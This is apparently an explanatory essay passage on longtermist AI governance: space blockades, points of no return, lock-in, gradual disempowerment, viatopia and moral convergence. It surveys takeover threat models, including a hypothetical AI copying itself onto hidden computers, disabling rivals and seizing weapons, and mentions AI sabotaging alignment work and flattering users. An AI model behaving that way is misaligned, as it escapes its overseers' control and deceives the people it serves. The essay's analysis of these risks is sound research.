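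The blockade would become easier once the leader had mines and factories in space. It could build with materials from space, while its rivals would still have to overcome the Earth's gravity. It could also send what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, to prevent anyone who got past the blockade from settling there. But the probes would have to be at least as fast as the people they were meant to stop.

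### What space law says about ownership

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. The Space Review points out that the treaty's language, which calls space the "province of all" mankind, reflects a time when people expected states to run everything there. The treaty is less clear about private companies. Since 2015, American law has allowed US citizens to own the resources they extract in space, though not the asteroid or moon the resources came from.

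*How to Make the Future Better* says it is currently unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. A company that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could say it was only using sunlight and claimed no territory. The Artemis Accords, an American-led set of principles for exploring space, are not binding. A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

*How to Make the Future Better* proposes adding a clause to future laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Countries could also agree on limits that would take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement might be easiest on questions that aren't urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. Governments give up little by accepting such a limit now,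 but for the same reason they may not take it seriously. Forethought expects widespread settlement to happen perhaps only a few years after people realise it is coming.

### Other civilisations

Even an entity that controlled every launch from the Earth might not be alone in space. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached the Milky Way by now from any of about 2.6 million galaxies. One that set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have come from any of 388 million. There is no sign that any civilisation has done so, which suggests that expanding civilisations are probably very rare, although they could instead be hiding. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that probes could already be here, unnoticed, with instructions to stop anyone else from spreading.

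In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson tried to estimate how rare such civilisations are. They assume life must get through several very unlikely steps before it produces an advanced civilisation. If there are n steps, the chance that life on a planet has completed them all rises roughly as the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that has been habitable for twice as long is about 64 times as likely to have produced an advanced civilisation.

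Most civilisations should then appear far in the future, on planets around long-lived stars. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a forum post, puts humanity in the first 1% of civilisations of its type. Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by supposing that some civilisations expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new ones from arising there. On this account, humanity had to appear early because no empty space will be left later. Nobody on Earth would see the expanding civilisations yet because they expand so fast that they arrive soon after their light does.

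On this model, expanding civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the upper figure is less than 1% of the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg thought probes could reach.

The estimate is very uncertain because it treats the date of humanity's appearance as typical of civilisations that go on to expand, and humanity is the only known example. If there were few difficult steps and planets rarely stayed habitable for long, humanity might not be early, and there would be much less reason to expect neighbours. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if all life on Earth died out.

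If Hanson and colleagues are right, an Earth-based ruler could still control millions of galaxies, and might keep them after meeting its alien neighbours if defence is easier than attack. Setting out slightly late would barely shrink its territory. Suppose the ruler and a neighbour both expand at almost the speed of light and would meet in 200 million years. If the ruler started a million years late, the border would be about half a million light years closer to home, and its territory would be less than 1% smaller. But if an equally fast rival left Earth ten years before it, the ruler could be left with almost nothing outside the solar system.

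## How long the future stays open after superhuman AI

Most people may lose any say in who sends ships to other galaxies long before anyone launches them. Kokotajlo makes a general version of this point in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020). He thinks the date that matters to people planning careers in AI safety is the *point of no return*, when they can no longer do much to reduce the risk. These people often ask instead when AI will take over, and imagine AI systems giving humans orders and controlling every army. The point of no return could come years before AI systems rule anybody, and even before anyone deploys a superhuman one.

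In one example, a company has built a superhuman AI but keeps it isolated because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon release their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them not to. The company could oppose those systems only with its own AI, which is just as dangerous. An AI takeover might take years, but its opponents already have no way to stop it.

In another example, no single AI is very powerful yet, but weaker systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that every attempt to slow development fails politically. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, but propaganda has made politics so tribal that no government will listen to warnings. The pauses and accords of 2026 suggest that companies and governments could still respond to warnings then, at least briefly.

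Different groups can pass the point of no return at different times. Outside researchers may lose all influence over a project while its chief executive can still stop it. Kokotajlo adds that influence may fade over several years and may already be fading. If a group's influence fell by a fifth each year, the group would have about half of it left after three years and about a tenth after ten, without losing control on any particular day.

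### Four events that may fall years apart

Superhuman AI could arrive, the public could pass its point of no return, one entity could become visibly dominant, and that entity could make its control permanent, all at different times. Here are two invented sequences:

| Event | Slow sequence | Fast sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI arrives | Year 0: several companies release it | Day 0: one project has it |
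| Point of no return for the public | Year 6: governments depend on these companies for most of their revenue and can't pass laws that the companies oppose | Day 3: the AI copies itself onto computers that nobody can find |
| Visible dominance | Year 15: one company absorbs its rivals and openly overrules governments | Day 20: the AI disables rival projects and seizes key weapons |
| Permanent control | Year 40: the company's AI systems can check and replace one another indefinitely | Day 60: loyal copies of the AI run every essential service |

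Voters could change the outcome for six years in the slow sequence, but for only three days in the fast one. In the slow sequence, elections then continue for another nine years without affecting the outcome. The order of events can vary too. In the propaganda example, the point of no return comes before superhuman AI arrives. A company that became dominant in year 15 might still fall in year 20.

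AI may take a long time to spread even after it becomes very capable. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of knowledge work in less than 3 years, and a 50% chance that it will do so in less than 10. A long delay would give voters and regulators more time to react. But it wouldn't protect them from a company that used its AI mainly for research, because that company could pull far ahead while most offices still worked much as before.

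### How ten years of power could become a million

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that rulers don't need the technology for permanent control when they first take power. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to find ways to stay for another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Their control could also deepen over time. They might at first only keep themselves in office, and later lock in particular laws.

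The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone knows how to make an institution last a million years. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, and he considers it possible that the American founders reached it. The Constitution has helped liberal values survive, in modified form, for about 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first and uses AI to enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have shaped the long-run future.

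After n terms, the leaders in MacAskill's example have ruled for 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. This passes a million years in the 17th term and a trillion in the 37th. But each term also carries some risk of a coup, a war or a disastrous mistake, and the result depends on how that risk changes:

| Risk of losing power in each term | Chance of lasting 17 terms (over a million years) | Chance of lasting 37 terms (over a trillion years) | Chance of lasting forever |
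|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the term) | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 81% | 81% | 81% |

With a constant 10% risk per term, the leaders will probably lose power within seven terms, or 1,270 years. As terms get longer, the yearly risk falls from about 1% in the first term to about 1 in 6 million in the 17th. But the risk per term stays at 10%, so over enough terms the leaders eventually lose power.

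To have any chance of ruling forever, the leaders need longer terms and a risk per term that falls fast enough for all the risks to add up to a finite total. For example, risks that start at 10% and halve each term add up to 20%. The risks in the middle row also shrink, but their total grows without limit.

A regime could still determine most of the future without lasting forever. If every term carried a 1% risk, it would have about a 50% chance of surviving 69 terms, or about 6 × 10²¹ years. Whether the risk could fall that low depends on where it comes from. Loyal AI systems might make a military coup almost impossible after the first term, but a flaw they all shared would remain a danger in every later term.

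The early years matter most to anyone who wants to remove the leaders. If the leaders' risk of losing power halves each term, they have a 19% chance of ever losing it. About 10 percentage points of that come in the first ten years, and another 4.5 in the next twenty.

### Losing influence when nobody takes power

The future could also stop being open without any entity gaining decisive power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of civilisation through ordinary competition, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

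Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's work, so they can't neglect human needs too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate influence, and that it's hard to notice because no society has ever been without it. AI could end this dependence in the economy, culture and the state.

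For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to paying workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their power as consumers. Companies that keep humans in charge of decisions will lose business to faster companies that don't. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

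People might still become richer throughout this process. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when humans live well but control a shrinking part of the economy. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to afford food or land because AI systems could use the same resources more profitably. In one simplified model in their paper, wages rise during early automation and collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages could mislead people about what comes later.

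An ideology that destroys its followers also loses the people who spread it, which has always limited how much damage an idea could do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the mild example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, these posts became training data for later models, and users can now easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly.

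States need people to pay taxes, fight and run the administration. A government that could get its money from AI companies and use machines for the fighting and administration would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue. Norway shows that oil wealth needn't ruin a democracy, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes.

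One obvious response is to use one of these systems to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But people would then come to depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* calls passing the problem around like this a "shell game", because it puts more strain on whichever system has to keep humans in power.

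*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's distinction between AI systems *dominating* people by exercising power over them, *incapacitating* them by making it harder for them to get what they want, and *disenfranchising* them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment could disenfranchise people without dominating or incapacitating them, so they might not feel they had lost anything.

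Losing influence to AI would be a point of no return only if people couldn't recover it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), surviving humans are permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) suggests one way that could happen. In its mathematical model, a society that relies on AI past some threshold loses a skill so completely that policy alone can't bring it back if the AI disappears. Perfectly reliable AI creates the greatest long-term vulnerability in the model, because people never have to practise. The paper recommends drills without AI, much as aviation authorities encourage pilots to fly manually. It also says that nobody has yet run the long-term studies needed to test the threshold.

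### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, accepts that wages may disappear but argues that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, competition between them may push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners would also decide which cultural products to pay for, and people could copy others whose choices had visibly worked out well for them.

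In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered this argument with two historical examples. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections, but it mostly failed to share in the new wealth that industry created. Kings once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that early ownership doesn't guarantee lasting control. But the new wealth and power went to other humans, who wanted it for themselves, so the examples don't show that AI systems would end up with it.

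A small share of wealth outside human control could eventually matter if it grew faster than the rest. Suppose AI systems that no human controls own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. They would own half of all wealth after about 92 years, but only about 9% after 46. A tax could easily stop their share from growing in year 46, if the government still wanted to impose one.

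It's also hard to see how the people at the top would lose power if their AI systems were well aligned. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks how competition would disempower the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the leading AI companies. These leaders could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming, and they are few enough to make a deal with one another. The piece guesses that all humans are about ten times less likely to be disempowered despite solved alignment than the world is to face either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

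In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who co-wrote the original paper says that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not solve collective problems such as arms races, though he isn't certain. If several small states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. Or each might try to commit itself to an aggressive position before the others, while the less capable ones rejected any complicated deal for fear of a trap. He thinks the crucial question is whether collective problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

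*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also suggests a version in which people help disempower themselves. Companies sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks, because most people prefer such systems. People who insist on honest AI and careful oversight start fewer companies and hold a shrinking share of the economy. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which may be unlikely if millions of AI systems are meanwhile working on alignment. If those systems are good enough to make progress, they should get better at the work. If they are bad enough to sabotage it, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

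A gradual process should at least be easier to notice than a sudden one. One argument for leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later is that people could learn about it as it unfolds and respond with the help of powerful AI. But those who notice the problem must still be able to act. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should enact taxes on AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

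People may not accept their decline as quietly as the gradual scenarios suggest. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios leave out the feedback that would slow the process and include only the feedback that makes things worse. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps protecting workers from the worst effects.

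Resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but workers who broke machines didn't stop industrialisation. Protesters would have a better chance of succeeding while the economy and the police still depended on people. A country that protected its workers might also fall behind, unless its neighbours did the same or couldn't threaten it.

It seems more likely that a few people would keep control than that everyone would lose it. Everyone else would lose their chance to shape the future in either case, but the difference matters a lot for the long-run outcome because those few might later share their power or use it well.

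### What people could still influence

While the future is still open, people can affect which project leads, and can change the size of its lead through security against theft, export controls and investment. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan also have influence because the supply chain for advanced chips runs through them. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, these countries would have substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when chips are the bottleneck and new factories take a long time to build. They would lose much of that power once the leader could make everything itself.

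People can also affect what values AI systems are given and whom they obey. MacAskill argues in the same essay that a project building superintelligence could become something like a world government without planning to. The project would have to decide whose orders the system should follow, and the obvious choice is its own board. If the system then did almost all the world's work, the board would be governing the world, and it would be up to the board whether to give that power back. Rules about who sits on the board, and who can overrule it, are therefore much easier to change before the system is built than after.

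Values could also shift through ordinary use of AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their output doesn't reflect their human members' values, important economic and cultural work could drift away from what people want while humans are still involved in all of it.

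The division of power may stay open for longer. A country that has taken the lead could still spread control among several companies and branches of government, and could give ordinary citizens superintelligent advisers to help them protect their rights. People can also decide which of these arrangements will expire.

MacAskill doesn't expect the long-run future to be fully settled soon. He measures uncertainty about how good the future will be by its variance, and expects this to fall by about a third this century, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100. This estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. Some of the remaining uncertainty might also be about things that nobody could influence.

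### Temporary commitments and a slower transition

*How to Make the Future Better* proposes that major new laws and institutions should end after a fixed time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, since the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and permanent ones replaced them nine years later. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary.

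Choosing the length of a temporary law would be difficult in a world with very fast AI. If AI systems think 100 times as fast as people, a 20-year law lasts for 2,000 years of their time. The essay suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of AI thinking would end in about ten weeks, which would leave human voters very little time to decide on a replacement.

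An expiry date is useful only if somebody can enforce it. A ruler who no longer fears courts or soldiers can renew any law they like. Expiry dates also bring back the commitment problem between rival states, so a country that expects to grow weaker might reasonably prefer a permanent treaty.

Slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many irreversible decisions at once. MacAskill thinks American and Chinese leaders might both want this, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten anyone already in power. Cooperation is easier because each country would probably discover if the other broke an agreement, and could then respond. They could limit how many chips or power stations they built each year, but improvements in software would be much harder to control.

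China could also let the United States go ahead alone in return for a guaranteed share of the benefits. MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of getting all of it. This is true for anyone who values the last slice less than the first, but it wouldn't persuade an agent that wanted as many resources as possible. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and others, presents a broader plan for delaying superintelligence, which Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast.

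A short delay might grow into a long one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) imagines the leading country pausing frontier AI development for one month. Its leaders might then realise that they need another month, and later decide to take several more. The country could also invite the rest of the world to a one-month constitutional convention, which might agree on a one-year constitution and then renegotiate it.

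This is lock-in escape velocity used for a better purpose, and the odds compound in the same way. If the leaders have a 90% chance of extending the pause each month, it has about a 31% chance of lasting a year and almost no chance of lasting ten. To last, it would need longer extensions or growing support. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that rulers who want to stay in power will probably keep wanting to, while participants in a pause may change their minds as they learn more. Another worries that advertising a short pause as the start of a long one would make it harder to win support for even one month.

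### The long reflection, and who would guard it

MacAskill and Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best kind of society would be before making irreversible decisions. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill introduces the more general idea of *viatopia*, a halfway stage at which a society is on course for one of the best futures it could have. A long reflection is one possible form of viatopia.

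Unlike a utopia, viatopia doesn't require anyone to know what kind of society they ultimately want. A teenager who doesn't know what career they want can still benefit from a good education. MacAskill suggests that a society could likewise benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe, whatever its people eventually decide to do. It should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time.

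One commenter asks how aiming for viatopia differs from solving urgent problems one at a time, which would also involve pursuing wealth and safety. The two approaches differ when these aims conflict. For example, faster AI progress might cure diseases sooner, while slower progress would give people more time to make wise decisions. Someone aiming for viatopia has a reason to accept later cures if faster progress would close off good futures, though the concept doesn't specify how long a delay to accept.

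A more serious objection is that keeping options open itself requires strong control. During a long reflection, somebody would have to stop impatient groups from claiming distant galaxies, building agents whose only goal is to expand, or seizing power. MacAskill's list of what viatopia might need includes institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. *How to Make the Future Better* acknowledges that relying on a single leading country or project increases the risk of autocracy. A commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* argues that a series of increasingly long constitutional conventions might just lock the world in for increasingly long periods.

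Suppose a period of reflection must last 10,000 years, and its guardians keep order for ten terms, each twice as long as the one before, with a 10% risk of failure in each. The reflection has only about a 35% chance of lasting the full 10,000 years. The guardians could improve the odds by lowering the risk with each term, but they would then have the same means of staying in power as a ruler who never intended to leave.

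Narrower powers would make this less dangerous. Guardians who could only block launches and destroy certain weapons would have less influence over daily life than a world government with general authority. Several independent groups could share the job, so that no single group could misuse it. But each extra group with the power to open the way to space might use it early. Somebody would also have to decide when people had reflected for long enough. If the guardians decided this themselves, they could keep saying it was too soon.

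## Whether the first decisive entity determines the outcome

If the guardians of a long reflection never stepped down, or some other entity gained lasting power, the long-run outcome might depend on who held that power. People sometimes say that the first such entity would "determine" the future, which could mean anything from making some outcomes more likely to settling every detail.

### Measuring how much it matters

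Suppose we could give every possible future a score for how good it is. The variance of those scores measures our uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between entities + average variance within each entity

The variance between entities comes from differences in their expected scores. The variance within an entity is the uncertainty that remains once we know which entity came first. Dividing the variance between entities by the total variance gives the share of the uncertainty that the first entity's identity explains.

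Suppose two entities are equally likely to come first. Their expected scores are 60 and 40, and each entity's score has a standard deviation of 20. Both expected scores are 10 points from the overall average of 50, so the variance between entities is 10² = 100. The variance within each entity is 20² = 400. Which entity comes first therefore explains 100/500, or 20%, of the total variance.

That would be a lot for a single event, but it wouldn't determine the outcome. If the scores follow a bell curve and we draw one future for each entity, the entity with the lower expected score has the better future about 24% of the time.

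| Expected scores | Standard deviation of each | Chance that the better entity comes first | Share explained by identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 60 and 40 | 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 60 and 40 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 20 | 99% | 1% |
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 50% | 0% |

Identity can matter even when its share of the variance is low. If the better entity has a 99% chance of coming first, the share is low because there is little uncertainty about which will come first, but replacing it with the other would still lower the score by 20 points. The share also doesn't reflect differences in risk. If one entity always produced a score of 50 and the other had an even chance of producing 0 or 100, identity would explain none of the variance, but anyone who wanted above all to avoid the worst outcome would still care which came first.

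### What MacAskill's estimate implies

The same measure helps interpret MacAskill's estimate in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

The expected fall in variance is the share of the variance explained by everything that happens before 2100. So if his estimate is right, learning which entity had gained lasting power by 2100, or that none had, would explain at most a third of the variance.

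This ceiling is low partly because such an entity may not exist by then. Suppose one has a 50% chance of arising this century, its identity would then explain 60% of the variance, and nothing else this century matters. If futures with and without such an entity have the same average score and the same spread, the expected fall in variance is 30%. MacAskill's estimate is therefore compatible with the entity's identity mattering a great deal if one arises.

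He bases the estimate on his judgement of how likely AGI-enforced institutions, immortal rulers, designed successors and space settlement are, and how soon they could arrive. He cites forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not cause explosive technological and industrial growth. Someone could accept all of this and still estimate that variance falls by a tenth or by two thirds.

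### Rulers who share power or change their minds

The first ruler might give power away. If every possible first ruler would soon hand over to the same kind of elected assembly, it would hardly matter which one came first. But if only some would, the ruler's identity would determine whether anyone else ever got a say. MacAskill thinks a dictator may well want to stay in power indefinitely.

The first decisive entity might also contain factions. Learning that a large democracy had come first would tell us less about the future than learning that a particular dictator had, because the democracy's citizens would still disagree about what to do.

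How they made decisions could then matter as much as which country they belonged to. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a majority could ban something it values little but a minority values enormously. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group rather than to say what they think is right.

The result could also depend on when people divide up the universe. If they did it while they were still fairly poor, many would settle for a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others. Once everyone was rich, the same people might want galaxies of their own.

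A ruler could also keep power but change their mind about how to use it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start together will still be close after each walks 10 metres, but after 100 miles a small difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humanity has done very little moral reflection, so agreement today may be a poor guide to whether people would agree after much more of it.

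Suppose reflection works like a random walk. Two rulers start with expected scores of 60 and 40, and each step of reflection adds 4 to the variance of the final score. The ruler's identity explains 50% of the variance after 25 steps, 20% after 100 and about 2% after 1,000. The two rulers might still create completely different futures, but after 1,000 steps their starting scores would be a poor guide to which future would be better.

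Real reflection probably wouldn't be completely random. A religious ruler might ask AI advisers to explore every question except whether the religion is true. A ruler with inconsistent preferences might prefer freedom to safety, safety to tradition, and tradition to freedom. To become consistent, they would have to give up at least one of these preferences, and which one they gave up might depend on who was advising them at the time. MacAskill suggests in a footnote to the Forethought series that in cases like this, the results of reflection may be especially sensitive to circumstances.

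### Would every ruler reach the same conclusions?

The first ruler's identity would matter much less if any ruler would eventually work out what was right and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed that even a global dictator would do this. They think it unlikely, because powerful people would have to reach accurate moral views and want to act on them.

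People already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, which is one reason for optimism. But these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. For example, a group that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and a group that wants people to get whatever they prefer will both support curing diseases. With enough technology, the first group might turn people into minds that feel constant bliss and want nothing, which the second might consider a disaster.

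Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church had defended polygamy, but in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A ruler with no one to fear would not face such pressure.

Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, is another reason for optimism, although we judge that progress by values we learned from the societies it produced. Some of it happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do this, and developers could design digital minds that never complained about being servants. Future moral progress might therefore depend on powerful people noticing wrongs that no victim points out.

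Superintelligent advisers could help by correcting errors of fact and reasoning. But politicians today mostly choose advisers who share their outlook, and a ruler could do the same with AI. Even a ruler who asked for impartial advice might not follow it. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the problem to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

Extreme wealth might make rulers more generous, because they could satisfy all their ordinary wants and still have almost everything left. But a ruler might also have unlimited wants, such as ever more shrines to themselves. Today's billionaires aren't a very encouraging example. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

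In their main argument against convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider two views about morality. According to *moral realism*, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, the truth might seem strange or even alien to most people, which would make a ruler more likely to ignore it or avoid learning it.

If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with the same ones. Even two people who decided to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

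This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement. It matters for the value of the future mainly if small disagreements would greatly reduce that value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. They argued in an earlier essay that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best one possible. If many futures would be nearly as good as each other, rough agreement would be enough, and the ruler's identity would matter less.

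The extent of convergence also affects whether people should care more about AI taking over than about which humans take over. If hardly any two beings would agree after reflection, it matters which human comes first as well as whether a human or an AI does. If most humans, AI systems and aliens would agree, neither matters much. Worrying only about whether a human or an AI comes first makes sense if humans would agree with one another but not with AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that combination less plausible than it first appears. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same specific goal, so humans would need some other reason to agree, such as very strong arguments for one view, and those arguments might persuade an AI as well.

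### Trade between people with different values

People who never agree about what is valuable can still make deals. For example, most people might want pleasant lives in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority got the other galaxies, both could have almost everything they wanted. Two groups might also agree on a *hybrid good* that satisfies both their views. People who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise.

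Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible. It would also make the first entity's identity less important. But power would have to be shared widely enough for minorities to have something to offer, since a dictator who already owned every galaxy would have no need to trade.

A small ruling group is also less likely to include anyone with the right values. Suppose one person in a thousand would reach the correct moral view and act on it. A random group of 10 people has a 1% chance of including such a person, while a random group of 5,000 has a more than 99% chance.

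Trade helps less when two groups want to use all the same resources in different ways. Two religions that each wanted to fill the universe with temples to their own god would gain little from a deal, since no temple would satisfy both. Moorhouse and MacAskill think people who want as many resources as possible would often face this problem.

Dividing power also makes threats possible. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover handed over a galaxy. If even a small share of resources went into carrying out such threats, the suffering might outweigh much of the good elsewhere. One advantage of concentrated power is that a single secure ruler would have no rivals to make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the problem important but say they haven't looked into it very far.

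### The character of people who seize power

MacAskill thinks a world dictator would probably be worse than an average person given the same power. People who seek and win that kind of power are more likely to have the *dark tetrad* traits of sadism, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Such a person might torture their enemies for fun. Dictators also have less opportunity to improve their moral views, because they don't have to justify themselves to anyone or listen to people who disagree.

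For the claim about character, he cites articles on the psychology of dictatorship, from Scientific American, and on the psychopathology of dictators. Past dictators often had to betray or kill their rivals to gain power, whereas the head of an AI company might gain decisive power mainly by being in the right job at the right time. Nobody has data on how such people behave, but anyone who used that position to take over the world would have shown an unusual willingness to override other people.

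If would-be dictators are all similarly bad, whether any of them comes first matters more than which one does. Suppose one of two would-be dictators is sure to win, both are equally likely to, and their expected scores are 20 and 25, with a standard deviation of 20 each. The winner's identity then explains less than 2% of the variance in the score. Adding a democratic coalition as a third equally likely winner, with an expected score of 60 and the same standard deviation, raises this to 44%.

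A ruler could do great harm without being a sadist. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that there is some reason for hope because people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept this but reply that harming is easier than helping, so when people pursue benefits for themselves and those close to them, the side effects on everyone else tend to be bad. For example, a ruler who wanted a magnificent palace might create millions of digital workers to design it and never ask whether they were suffering.

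### Would the effects wash out?

Even if the first ruler's choices made a large difference at first, later events might cancel it. This is the *wash-out objection*. In its simplest form, events that nullify the effect arrive at a constant rate r, so the probability that the effect survives to time t is

e^(−rt)

If r is 0.001 a year, the effect has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

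The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), uses this formula to test *longtermism*, the view that what we should do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health grant produces about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other grant reduces the risk of human extinction, and he cautiously assumes that it raises the chance of civilisation surviving the next thousand years by only 2 in 100 trillion. The far-future value of that grant is

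p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change in the chance of survival, and V(t) is the value civilisation produces each year, starting a thousand years from now.

If humanity stays on Earth, Tarsney sets V at 6 billion years of healthy life a year. Multiplying by p gives 0.00012, so the difference would have to last about 83 million years on average to match the public health grant. If humanity instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time, so a tenfold fall in r can raise the other grant's value about 10,000-fold.

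| Rate of nullifying events, r | Average time until the first one | Grant's value if humanity stays on Earth (public health = 1) | Grant's value if humanity settles space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 1,000 years | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.0001 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.001 | About 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.01 | About 47 million |

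With space settlement, the extinction grant does better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, meaning that the first nullifying event takes more than about 7,400 years to occur on average. The result depends heavily on r, and nobody knows its value.

The model also applies to the first ruler. The ruler's identity has a lasting effect only if the world the ruler creates lasts and the different world that would otherwise have existed would also have lasted. Suppose a ruler gives digital minds legal rights in 2060, but any other ruler would have done the same by 2200. The effect lasts at most 140 years, even if the rights last forever. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for changes in values and institutions than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes or make the same changes later.

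MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide to r. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still settles in one slot. Similarly, a ruler with permanent control would have removed the main causes of past change, such as deaths and successions.

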